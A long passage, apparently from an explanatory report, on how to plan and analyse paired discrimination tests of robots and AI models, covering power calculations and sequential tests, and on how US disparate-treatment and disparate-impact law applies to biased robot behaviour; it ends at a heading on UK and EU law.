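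Testers can separate group effects from random variation by comparing the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeats of one request. When Morla and colleagues did this, the number of results above the noise floor fell from 32 to 10 out of 40. They also began estimating the noise separately for each applicant, because a robot may be steady at wide doorways but erratic at narrow ones, and pooling its errors from both would overstate how much the spread should vary by chance.

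A second method is a randomization test. If the names make no difference, an applicant's six scores are equally likely to be matched to the six names in any order. The researchers shuffle the group labels within each applicant's six scores 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data show a pattern at least as strong as the real data. The test needs no noise floor and does not assume a bell curve.

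Morla and colleagues average each group's scores over all the applicants and use the difference between the highest and lowest averages as the test's measure. This difference grows when the same group repeatedly scores higher or lower than the others. The spread between each applicant's highest and lowest scores would not work, because shuffling the labels leaves it unchanged, so it could never be significant.

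The benchmark results comprise 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, across 34 combinations of model, task and prompt style. In two combinations, both with Llama, the spread was clearly above the noise, but the randomization test found no consistent order among the groups. In four others, all in hiring, the order was consistent, but the spread was no larger than chance would produce.

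White men's names scored lowest in all four combinations, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50 percent of applicants with white men's names and 65 percent of those with Black women's names. The direction of the pattern is less certain than its existence, because Black men's names scored lowest, by a wider margin, in a fifth combination that narrowly missed significance.

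The benchmark used only five names per group, so Morla and colleagues cannot fully separate group effects from the effects of particular names. A doorway test with one tester per group has the same weakness, and the randomization test cannot correct it.

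## How many pairs are needed

A well-controlled test can still miss a real difference if it has too few pairs. Suppose the hospital robot waits in 90 percent of meetings with white visitors and 85 percent of meetings with Black visitors. On a busy ward, that gap would make an extra Black visitor stop at the door every day, but a test with 100 pairs could easily fail to distinguish it from chance.

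Before testing, researchers should choose the smallest gap they want to be able to find, a significance level, and a level of power, then calculate how many pairs they need. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the risk they accept of reporting a difference when none exists. Power, usually 80 percent, is the probability that the test will find the chosen gap if it is real.

### McNemar's test

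The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which ignores concordant pairs. If b is the number of pairs in which the robot waits only for the white visitor, and c the number in which it waits only for the Black visitor, then

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If group makes no difference, the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, b and c, should be similar. The difference between them is significant at the 5 percent level if (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) is above 3.84. In the earlier example of 200 doorway pairs, 24 discordant pairs went in one direction and 10 in the other, which gives 14² ÷ 34, or about 5.8. By this test, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent by the sign test, which is the exact version of the same test. Researchers should use the exact version when discordant pairs are few. With five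 or fewer, no result can be significant at the 5 percent level, because even five pairs would all go in the same direction by chance about 6 percent of the time.

The number of pairs a study needs follows from the same reasoning. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual entry for a statistics program, gives a formula that, for differences in either direction, becomes

n = [z(α/2) × √p + z(β) × √(p − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

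Here p is total discordance and δ is the difference between the two rates. The two z values, taken from the bell curve, are 1.96 for 5 percent significance and 0.84 for 80 percent power. The first term in the brackets allows for the variation expected if there were no true difference, and the second for the variation expected if the difference is δ.

For a robot that waits 90 percent of the time for one group and 85 percent for the other, δ is 0.05, but p can take many values:

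| Discordance | Waits only for the white visitor | Waits only for the Black visitor | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 22% (the two runs are unrelated) | 13.5% | 8.5% | 689 |

The gap is five points in every row. In the first row, the two visitors meet the robot in nearly identical conditions, so it rarely treats them differently by chance. In the last row, how the robot treats one visitor doesn't help predict how it will treat the other.

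Researchers can also use the formula to calculate the smallest gap that a study of a given size could reliably detect. With 200 pairs and 17 percent discordance, as in the earlier example, this minimum detectable effect is about 8 percentage points. A study of that size would detect a true five-point gap only about 40 percent of the time. An audit of how unemployment specialists respond to Czech and Roma enquirers used McNemar's test to plan its minimum detectable effect in this way. The audit is listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economics experiments.

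Balanced scenes are the better choice because a given bias has more effect when the decision is close. Under the threshold model from the discussion of unequal variance, the bias that produces rates of 90 and 85 percent in an easy scene produces a gap of almost ten points in a balanced one. Detecting that bias takes about 415 unrelated pairs in the balanced scene, compared with 689 in the easy one, even though balanced scenes produce more accidental discordance. Because of that discordance, a gap of only five points in a balanced scene would take about 1,570 unrelated pairs to detect.

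### When pairing helps

The share of discordant pairs is hard to know in advance. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warn in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that this makes paired audits difficult to plan, because power falls as that share rises. A small pilot helps only a little. If 6 of 40 pilot pairs are discordant, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 30 percent. The cautious choice is to assume that the two runs in a pair are unrelated and plan for 689 pairs.

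The benefit of pairing comes entirely from the correlation between the two results in each pair. In one of Stata's examples, a study has 100 pairs to detect a difference between 53 and 43 percent. Its power is 35 percent if that correlation is 0.2 and 87 percent if it is 0.8.

Poor pairing can make a study less precise than no pairing. Imai (2008), in *Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design*, shows this with four people whose outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 whatever treatment they receive. If researchers assign two of them to treatment completely at random, the variance of the estimated effect is 5/3. Pairing similar people, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, reduces it to 1/2. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 raises it to 5/2, because it rules out the balanced split, in which 1 and 4 are in one group and 2 and 3 are in the other.

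A robot could produce such a negative correlation if it went first in the second meeting to recover time lost by waiting in the first. Restoring the robot's saved state between visitors prevents this. In a well-run doorway test the correlation should be positive, since both visitors meet the same robot in the same light at the same door. A positive correlation can make the estimate much more precise. Imai reanalysed a Mexican health insurance experiment with 50 matched pairs of districts, in which the within-pair correlation was 0.48 and pairing cut the estimated variance almost in half.

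Researchers who pair their trials must also analyse them as pairs. Imai shows that ignoring the pairs biases the estimate of uncertainty, and the chi-square tests in FairYield have this problem.

### Why repetition cannot replace more testers

The figure of 469 applies only if every pair is independent. Pairs in live tests are rarely independent, because each tester's quirks affect all of that tester's runs.

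To measure the dependence, researchers can score each run +1 if the robot waits only for the white tester, −1 if it waits only for the Black tester and 0 otherwise. The correlation ρ shows how much more alike two runs by the same tester pair are than two runs by different pairs. Then

effective number of pairs = total runs ÷ [1 + (runs per tester pair − 1) × ρ]

Suppose ρ is 0.05 and 20 tester pairs do 50 runs each. Their 1,000 runs give only as much information as 290 independent ones. Each additional run adds less, and the effective number can never exceed the number of tester pairs divided by ρ, here 20 ÷ 0.05, or 400. A study that needs 469 independent pairs therefore can't be done with these 20 tester pairs, however many runs they do.

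| Tester pairs | Most they can ever be worth | Runs needed to be worth 469 | Runs per tester pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | Impossible | |
| 24 | 480 | About 19,400 | 810 |
| 40 | 800 | 1,077 | 27 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 732 | 12 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 583 | 6 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 is not small compared with the gap the study is meant to detect. With 15 percent discordance, it means that the true gap for one tester pair typically differs from the average by more than 8 percentage points, purely because of who the two people are. In the earlier example of testers' quirks, with a standard deviation of 10 points per person, ρ would be about 0.14. The study would then need at least 64 tester pairs, however many runs each pair completed.

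Forming new pairs from the same people does not solve the problem. Eight white and eight Black testers can form 64 pairs, but one tester's odd gait affects eight of them. Researchers who are short of money should generally recruit more people and ask each to do fewer runs.

The analysis also has to account for the dependence between runs by the same tester pair. The simplest way is to calculate the average gap for each pair and treat those averages as the data. A study with 40 tester pairs and 1,077 runs then has 40 observations. Running McNemar's test on all 1,077 runs as if they were independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

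### The same limit applies to scenarios

Text tests need no physical trials, so researchers can send the same 50 doorway scenarios to a model 1,000 times each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, those 50,000 runs provide less information than 500 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the correlation is 1, and the runs provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

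Repeating the same 50 scenarios is useful if the researchers' claim concerns only those scenarios, because it shows precisely how the model behaves in each. If the claim is about doorways in general, the scenarios are a sample of the situations the robot may meet, and only new scenarios make that sample larger. Fifty scenarios that differ only in the colour of the door provide much less information than 50 varied ones, since the model will respond to them in much the same way.

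A physical test has both limits at once. If every tester pair works through a range of scenarios, then roughly

1 ÷ effective pairs = ρ(testers) ÷ number of tester pairs + ρ(scenarios) ÷ number of scenarios + remainder ÷ total runs

where the remainder is 1 minus the two correlations. With 40 tester pairs, 50 scenarios and both correlations at 0.05, the first two terms add up to 0.00225. The effective number can therefore never exceed 444, and 469 is out of reach again, although 40 tester pairs would have been enough on their own. With 100 scenarios it becomes possible, but takes about 2,350 runs.

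### Measuring seconds instead of counting waits

Recording only whether the robot waited discards information. A visitor who loses half a second and one who loses six both count as "did not wait". For a measured outcome such as extra delay, the number of pairs is approximately

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the within-pair difference)² ÷ δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding. Suppose that delays vary with a standard deviation of 2 seconds and that the two delays in a pair correlate at 0.5. The within-pair differences then also have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and finding an average gap of half a second takes 126 pairs. If the delays were unrelated, it would take 252.

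Usually, many delays at a door are near zero and a few are very long, so calculations based on the bell curve may be inaccurate in small samples. A randomization test avoids this problem. Here, it would randomly swap the two visitors' delays within each pair.

Some outcomes have several categories with no natural order, such as waiting, going first or turning into another corridor. The Stuart–Maxwell test compares such outcomes by checking whether the pattern across all the categories differs between the two members of a pair. Vuolo and colleagues give sample-size calculations for this test.

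### Working with few physical trials

Robotics researchers face the same shortage when they compare two policies (versions of the software that chooses a robot's movements). *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials, and that many studies do not state whether so few trials can support their conclusions. In a doorway test with 15 percent discordance, 60 independent pairs could reliably detect a gap only if it were at least about 14 percentage points.

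Checking an ordinary test repeatedly as results come in, and stopping once they are significant, raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant result, that risk rises to about 19 percent. The usual remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance and wait for all of them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) instead introduces STEP, a method for yes-or-no outcomes that lets researchers stop early while keeping the risk of error below the chosen limit.

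Snyder and colleagues extend the idea to partial scores and continuous measurements with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. Applied to the doorway, with a wait scored as 1 and anything else as 0, the rule after each pair is

new X = old X × [1 + ξ × (score for the white visitor − score for the Black visitor)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. Researchers can change it as they go, but must fix it before seeing the next result. They stop and report a bias against Black visitors if X reaches 1 divided by the significance level, which is 20 for a 5 percent test. If no such bias exists, X does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often researchers check it.

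Concordant pairs leave X unchanged, so this method, like McNemar's test, uses only the discordant ones. With ξ at 0.5, X rises by 50% each time the robot waits only for the white visitor and falls by 50% each time it waits only for the Black visitor. Eight discordant pairs in a row against the Black visitor would raise X to 25.6 and end the test. To test for bias in both directions, researchers can keep a second total with the signs reversed and require either total to reach 40.

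Allowing early stopping makes the test less sensitive for a given number of pairs. In the example with 24 discordant pairs in one direction and 10 in the other, X ends at about 16, below the limit, although the same data are significant under McNemar's test. The method is useful when the gap is large, because the test can then end quickly.

On five pairs of policies for physical robot arms, a conventional plan would have used 500 trials. STEP needed 376 using only success and failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using scores for partly completed tasks. In simulation, the corresponding figures were 2,000, 1,280 and 598. A doorway test that measures delay in seconds might similarly save trials, though how many depends on how informative the extra detail is.

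Snyder and colleagues note that their method can also compare a single policy under two conditions, as a paired test does when only the visitor changes. But the method assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the same conditions. Twenty runs by one pair of testers violate that assumption, and early stopping makes the problem worse because a study may end before a second pair takes part.

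### Many groups, many tasks

A hospital will want to test for discrimination against more than one group and on more than one task. Comparing five groups with a reference group on four tasks requires 20 comparisons. If these are independent, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to 64 percent.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25 percent for each. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but each comparison then needs about 890 pairs instead of 469.

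A less costly approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the reported differences that are not real. The procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 ranks the results from the smallest probability value to the largest. It compares the first with 5 percent × 1/20, the second with 5 percent × 2/20, and so on, then reports every result down to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose the six smallest values, in percent, are:

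| Rank | Probability value | Limit for this rank | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.25 | No |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.50 | No |

Researchers would report all six with no correction, and only the first with the Bonferroni correction. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first survey of many tasks, where a false lead only means running a follow-up test. The stricter Bonferroni correction is better when a single reported difference will lead to an accusation.

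When each scenario includes more than two groups, Vuolo and colleagues recommend Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether any group is treated differently from the rest. Using one overall test avoids the false disparity that comes from comparing only the best-treated and worst-treated of six groups. If the test finds a difference, researchers can then compare particular pairs.

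Testing combinations of traits is more demanding because K two-valued traits produce 2ᴷ kinds of person. Race, sex and disability, with two values each, give eight kinds and 28 possible pairings. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) develops power calculations for audits that vary several such traits at once.

Testing one of these pairings directly, such as a Black woman in a wheelchair against a white woman in a wheelchair, takes no more pairs than any other comparison. Showing that the combination itself matters is much harder. To find out whether the race gap is five points wider among women than among men, researchers have to estimate each gap from half the pairs and subtract one from the other. Halving the pairs doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting doubles it again, so the study needs about four times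 as many pairs, roughly 1,880 instead of 469. A test planned to find an average race gap will usually be too small to detect this difference, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the gap is the same for women and men.

### One decision-maker or many

The meaning of a sample size also depends on what is being sampled. HUD's housing studies tested many agents, usually once each, so their results describe a housing market but reveal little about any one agent. The robots in a hospital fleet, by contrast, may all run the same model with the same prompt. Testing each of 500 such robots once amounts to testing one decision-maker 500 times.

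Regulators who want to identify individual discriminators in a market have few observations of each. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) examines how well résumé tests can identify them despite this limit. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the white ones. An employer that picked two of the four regardless of race would choose both white applicants one time in six, so this result alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

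Results from other employers make the evidence against a single employer much stronger. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers that called two applicants chose both white ones more often than the one time in six expected by chance. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 72 percent of the employers that called only the two white applicants were discriminating. For a later experiment with 2,305 job openings for college graduates, their estimate was at least 85 percent. Most employers in these studies barely discriminated, but a few did so heavily. In their best-fitting model of the later experiment, about 17 percent of employers discriminated, and white applicants' odds of a callback from those employers were about 50 times higher than Black applicants' odds.

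Detecting a useful number of discriminating employers takes more applications. With four applications per job, almost no employer can be identified as discriminating with 80 percent certainty. With ten, Kline and Walters calculate that a regulator using that threshold would correctly identify only 7 to 10 percent of discriminating employers and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. If 17 percent of employers discriminate, at most about one investigation in nine would be a mistake.

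The 80 percent threshold keeps the false discovery rate at or below 20 percent if the regulator has estimated accurately how common discrimination is. An ordinary significance test for each employer does not limit that rate. In the design with four applications, a test at the 1 percent level would flag employers with only a 33 percent probability of discriminating. If hardly any employers discriminated, nearly all the accusations based on such a test would be false.

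Opposite biases can cancel out across employers, as they can across scenes. In a Mexico City experiment with eight applications to each of 799 jobs, women received 3.3 percentage points more callbacks than men. Kline and Walters found that employers discriminated against men in at least 14 percent of the jobs and against women in at least 6 percent.

These methods exist because hundreds of applications would overwhelm an employer, but a robot's model has no such limit. With 10,000 independent scenarios and 15 percent discordance, researchers can measure one model's gap to within about 0.8 percentage points without using data from other models. That estimate would not describe a different model, just as thousands of applications to one employer would not describe a labour market.

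Some fleets fall between the two cases. Each hospital may write its own prompt, draw its own map and mount the cameras at a different height, so the same model behaves differently from site to site. The sites then resemble Kline and Walters' employers. A manufacturer with robots in 200 hospitals could run ten meetings at each and use the overall pattern to decide which sites to examine. A robot, unlike an employer, can be tested again, so a suspicious result would lead to several hundred more runs at that site instead of an accusation.

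### Showing that there is no meaningful gap

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the robot treats people equally. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, the robot waits for only the white visitor in 15 and only the Black visitor in 13. The net gap is one percentage point and far from significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of more than five points.

To support a claim of equal treatment, researchers need an equivalence test, which assumes that an important gap exists unless the data show otherwise. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This limits the risk of a false claim of equivalence to 5 percent. In the example, the interval runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points, so the researchers cannot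 claim equivalence even with a margin of five points.

If the true gap is zero and discordance is 15 percent, an 80 percent chance of success takes these numbers of independent pairs:

| Margin | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 514 |
| 3 points | 1,428 |
| 1 point | 12,846 |

Cutting the margin from five points to one multiplies the number of pairs needed by 25. A one-point margin is realistic for text scenarios but rarely for live testers. With a correlation of 0.05, 20 tester pairs could not establish even the five-point margin.

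Researchers have to choose the margin, meaning the largest gap they will treat as unimportant, because statistics alone cannot determine it. One way to choose is to calculate how many people a gap of that size would affect. If a robot meets 200 Black visitors a day at doorways, a gap of one percentage point means it stops about two more of them each day than it would if it treated them like white visitors. Researchers should set the margin before testing, preferably with some of the people who would be treated worse.

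A finding of no gap is also more convincing if researchers have shown that the test can detect one. They can check this by adding a known bias to a simulated robot. For example, if the robot waits for 90 percent of all visitors, they could change one in 18 of its "wait" decisions for Black visitors to "proceed", which lowers that group's rate to 85 percent. If they simulate the whole study 1,000 times with 469 pairs and 15 percent discordance, about 800 of the studies should detect the bias. With the bias removed, about 50 should still find a difference by chance. If 200 do, the analysis probably doesn't account for some dependence between runs.

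What a planted bias tests depends on where researchers insert it. A change to the final decision tests only the measurement and the statistics, because the altered software is given each visitor's group. An instruction in the model's prompt to go ahead of Black visitors also tests whether the model can identify them from what the camera shows. If the robot still treats both visitors alike, the model may not have followed the instruction or may not have detected the visitors' race, and the researchers need to find out which before they interpret an earlier result of no difference. Someone who is not analysing the data should choose which batches contain a planted bias, so that the analysts do not know which ones do.

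## Disparate treatment and disparate impact: what a paired test can prove

Even a gap that passes every statistical check has to fit a legal claim, and US law offers two. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. A paired test can be strong evidence of disparate treatment but reveals very little about disparate impact. These definitions come from employment and housing law, where courts have mainly developed both claims. Other statutes may cover a visitor in a hospital corridor.

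### Proving disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on employment discrimination. It prohibits an employer from discriminating against an individual in hiring, dismissal, pay or working conditions "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Congress amended the law in 1991 so that a worker can establish a violation by showing that race was "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had other reasons.

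Employers rarely admit to such a motive, so most workers rely on indirect evidence. A guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center (2012) begins its account of individual claims with the method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. The worker first shows suspicious facts, for example that he was qualified for a job but the employer rejected him and kept looking for someone else. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the worker must show that it is a pretext. The guide also covers mixed-motive cases and class claims. In a class claim, workers try to show that discrimination was the employer's regular practice, usually with statistics and individual accounts.

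A paired test suits all of these routes because matching the partners rules out many legitimate reasons in advance. Suppose a hospital says its robot went ahead of a Black visitor because she was walking slowly or because the linen was urgent. If her white partner walked at the same pace and met the robot on the same kind of delivery, neither reason explains why the robot treated them differently. One pair is not enough, because the difference may be due to chance, but a few hundred pairs can be enough.

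Title VII also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. An employer could not justify a robot that cut in front of Black workers by showing that it finished its rounds sooner.

### Proving disparate impact

Disparate-impact claims began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. The company required a high school diploma for the other departments and, on the day Title VII took effect, added two aptitude tests for new employees. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate and had applied these requirements alike to Black and white workers.

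The Court still held the requirements unlawful. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The company had not shown that either requirement predicted how well people did the jobs, and white employees without diplomas were already doing them satisfactorily.

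A paired test at the plant would have found no difference in treatment, because two applicants with the same education and test scores would have gotten the same result whatever their race. Matching them on education would have removed the difference that the rule used to screen applicants.

In 1991, Congress wrote the claim into Title VII. It now has these steps:

1. The worker demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
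2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative practice that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Workers must normally challenge each practice separately. If they can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, they may treat the whole process as one practice. A robot with a separate detector, captioning step and planner would probably fall under the general rule, because replaying one component at a time can show which one causes the gap. A vision-language-action model has fewer components that can be replayed separately, so it is a better candidate for the exception.

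Housing law follows a similar pattern. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a nonprofit challenged the way Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed non-elderly units in areas that were less than 10 percent white, and 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white. The Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it held that the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the statistical gap, as well as showing that the gap exists. A one-time decision may not count as a policy.

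Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that this causality requirement has led courts to leave history out when they assess segregation. The requirement should be easier to meet with a robot, because an engineer can change the robot's waiting rule and observe the result, which nobody can do with a city's housing market. A rule that the robot applies at every doorway is also clearly a policy.

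### Four robots at one doorway

Suppose that 30 percent of a hospital's Black visitors and 10 percent of its white visitors are slow, meaning that they need more than three seconds to get through the doorway. The difference may be because the Black visitors there are older on average. A robot "cuts off" a visitor if it moves before the person is through. Four robots with different rules, none of which ever cuts off a faster visitor, produce the following results.

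| Robot's behaviour | Slow visitors cut off: white, Black | All visitors cut off: white, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for everyone until the doorway is clear | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Waits exactly three seconds for everyone | 100%, 100% | 10%, 30% |
| Cuts off slow white visitors more often | 60%, 20% | 6%, 6% |
| Waits for a clear doorway if the visitor is white, three seconds if the visitor is Black | 0%, 100% | 0%, 30% |

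The first robot gives no grounds for a claim of disparate treatment or disparate impact. The last gives grounds for a treatment claim. Its results also differ between groups, but treatment is the natural claim because its rule is not neutral.

The three-second robot cuts off slow visitors but not fast ones, whatever their race, so a paired test that matches visitors on walking speed will find no difference however many pairs it includes. Yet Black visitors are three times as likely to have the robot drive into their path. In *Griggs*, the Court compared equal requirements of this kind to the fable in which a stork and a fox are given the same milk in a vessel that only one of them can drink from.

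The third robot cuts off slow white visitors three times as often as slow Black visitors, but its overall rates for the two groups are equal because fewer white visitors are slow. A hospital that checked only the overall rates would miss the unequal treatment. Equal rates do not help the white visitor on crutches, and Title VII protects individuals. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that majority-group workers do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

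Testers could miss the unequal treatment too. If every tester walks briskly, all four robots will pass, because the robots differ only in how they treat slow visitors. A paired test should therefore include pairs at several walking speeds, with both members of each pair walking at the same speed.

### The data an impact claim needs

A disparate impact claim depends on what happens to the people who actually meet the robot, without matching them on other characteristics. For the doorway, researchers would record the group and outcome of each visitor in a representative sample. The sample does not have to be large if the gap is wide. To detect a difference between rates of 10 and 30 percent with 80 percent power, they would need about 62 visitors from each group.

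The group labels are harder to obtain. In *Griggs*, the Court could use the census, but the census doesn't record how long people take to walk through a door, and hospitals don't usually ask visitors their race. Software could estimate race from video, but its errors may differ between groups and distort the result. It would be safer to ask a random sample of visitors their race as they leave and, with their consent, link their answers to the recordings.

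Employers already have group data in the reports they file with the federal government on their workers' race and sex. A proposed rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2026), would end all six kinds of these reports. The reports never covered visitors to a building, but without them it would be harder to establish even the race and sex of the workers who share corridors with robots.

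Controlled tests can supply part of the evidence if they vary the trait on which the neutral rule operates. Researchers can measure how often the robot cuts people off at each walking speed, then combine the results with a survey of real visitors:

share of a group cut off = sum over all speeds of (share of the group at that speed × probability of being cut off at that speed)

For the three-second robot, the probability is 0 for fast visitors and 1 for slow ones, which gives 10 and 30 percent. The calculation is reliable only if real visitors behave much as the testers did.

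Testing can also help find an alternative. Suppose slow visitors take five seconds to get through and the others take two, and the robot meets 400 people a day, half of them Black and half white. If the robot waited until the doorway was clear, it would spend two more seconds on each of the 80 slow visitors and one second less on each of the other 320. It would save 160 seconds a day overall and cut nobody off.

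### The four-fifths guideline

Employers often screen for disparate impact with a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The guideline compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact:

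ratio = selection rate of the less favoured group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

The rule was written for hiring and promotion, so it applies to a robot only by analogy, with a wait counted as a selection. In the example from the discussion of sample size, a robot waits for 90 percent of white visitors and 85 percent of Black visitors. The ratio is 85 ÷ 90, or 94 percent, so the robot passes easily. It would fail only if it waited for fewer than 72 percent of Black visitors. Yet the paired test planned in that example, with 469 independent pairs, would usually detect the five-point gap.

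Other examples show how little the guideline has to do with what a paired test measures:

| Example | More favoured group | Less favoured group | Ratio | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits, easy scene | 90% | 85% | 94% | Passes |
| Robot waits, difficult scene | 15% | 10% | 67% | Fails |
| Three-second robot lets the visitor through | 90% | 70% | 78% | Fails |
| Callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study | 9.65% | 6.45% | 67% | Fails |

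The first two rows could describe the same robot with the same bias. In the earlier threshold model, the same penalty lowers the rate from 90 to 85 percent in an easy scene and from 15 to 10 percent in a difficult one. The three-second robot fails the guideline even though its results are equal within every matched pair.

The result also depends on which outcome counts as a selection. The robot in the first row stops 10 percent of white visitors and 15 percent of Black visitors, so it stops Black visitors 50 percent more often. But the guideline applies only to the favourable outcome, which here is not being stopped, and those rates are 90 percent and 85 percent.

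Passing the guideline therefore does not defeat a treatment claim, which requires no minimum gap. It does not settle an impact claim either, since under the Uniform Guidelines, smaller differences may count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, points out that comparing outcomes across groups is a statistical method, not a third theory of discrimination. The same figures can serve as evidence in either kind of case.

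### Can a robot act "because of" race if nobody meant it to?

A paired test can show that changing the visitor's race, or a signal of it, changes what the robot does. It is less clear whether this proves disparate treatment. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court repeated that a treatment claim requires "a discriminatory intent or motive". A robot has neither in the ordinary sense, and its developers may have wanted it to treat everyone alike. No US court appears to have decided the question for a robot.

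One argument is that a decision based openly on race or sex can be disparate treatment even without ill will. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required women to pay in more than men because women live longer on average. The employer was not hostile to women and its generalisation was true, but the Court found sex discrimination because each woman's payment depended on her sex. The case seems similar when a robot receives a visitor's race in its prompt and changes its action because of it.

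The obvious objection is that the employer in *Manhart* chose to sort people by sex, while nobody at the hospital chose to sort visitors by race. The strength of this objection depends on how information about race reached the model. If an engineer added a field for race to the prompt, the hospital's position is close to that of the pension plan. If a captioning model mentioned race unprompted, nobody decided to classify visitors, although someone decided to pass the captions on unedited. The comparison to *Manhart* is weakest when the model receives only a camera image, because almost every picture of a person shows some skin.

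A broader argument relies on the words "because of", which courts often read as a causal test of whether the outcome would have been different if the person's race had been different. This is close to what a paired test measures. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopts this reading in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but in the same passage describes Title VII as concerned with motive. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Inclusive Communities*, likewise treated acting "because of" a trait as requiring intent. With a human manager, the two readings rarely lead to different results, since race usually affects a decision by affecting the manager's reasons. With a robot they can, for instance when a detector misses a dark-skinned visitor in poor light, because the visitor's race can then affect the outcome without anyone intending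 it.

A robot may also act on a proxy for race. Suppose it waits less often for anyone whom its captioning step describes as "loitering". The word seems neutral, but if two visitors stand in the same way for the same time and the software calls only the Black visitor "loitering", the word is not an independent reason for the robot's action, because the visitor's race led the software to use it. If the robot instead waits less often for everyone who wears a hooded sweatshirt, and Black visitors wear them more often, the rule is neutral and the claim is one of disparate impact. Disparate-impact law exists partly to deal with neutral criteria that fall more heavily on one group. A paired test can separate these cases by giving both visitors the same clothes and posture.

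The case for intent may strengthen once the developer has seen the results. A company that learns its robot gives way less often to Black visitors, and ships it unchanged, has at least accepted the difference. However, the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) that knowing a law will harm a group is not the same as intending the harm. There, the state gave military veterans preference for government jobs, knowing that nearly all of them were men.

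*Feeney* concerned a constitutional challenge to a rule that treated male and female veterans alike. A paired test that finds a difference between matched visitors suggests that the robot is not following such a rule, so the precedent helps the developer less than it first seems. The company's knowledge of the gap also matters as evidence of intent. If the company refuses to install a software update that would remove the gap at no cost, a court could reasonably ask why it refused.

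Basing liability on knowledge could discourage companies from testing, since a company that doesn't test has no results to explain. That is a good reason to require tests or let outsiders run them, but a weak reason to excuse a company that has seen the results. On balance, the case for disparate treatment is strong when the system uses race as an explicit input, reasonable when a developer knowingly keeps a gap it could easily remove, and doubtful when the gap arises unnoticed inside a model or a detector. The Supreme Court has noted that disparate-impact claims help counteract "unconscious prejudices" that are hard to classify as disparate treatment, and an unnoticed bias in a model is the closest equivalent to such a prejudice.

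### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

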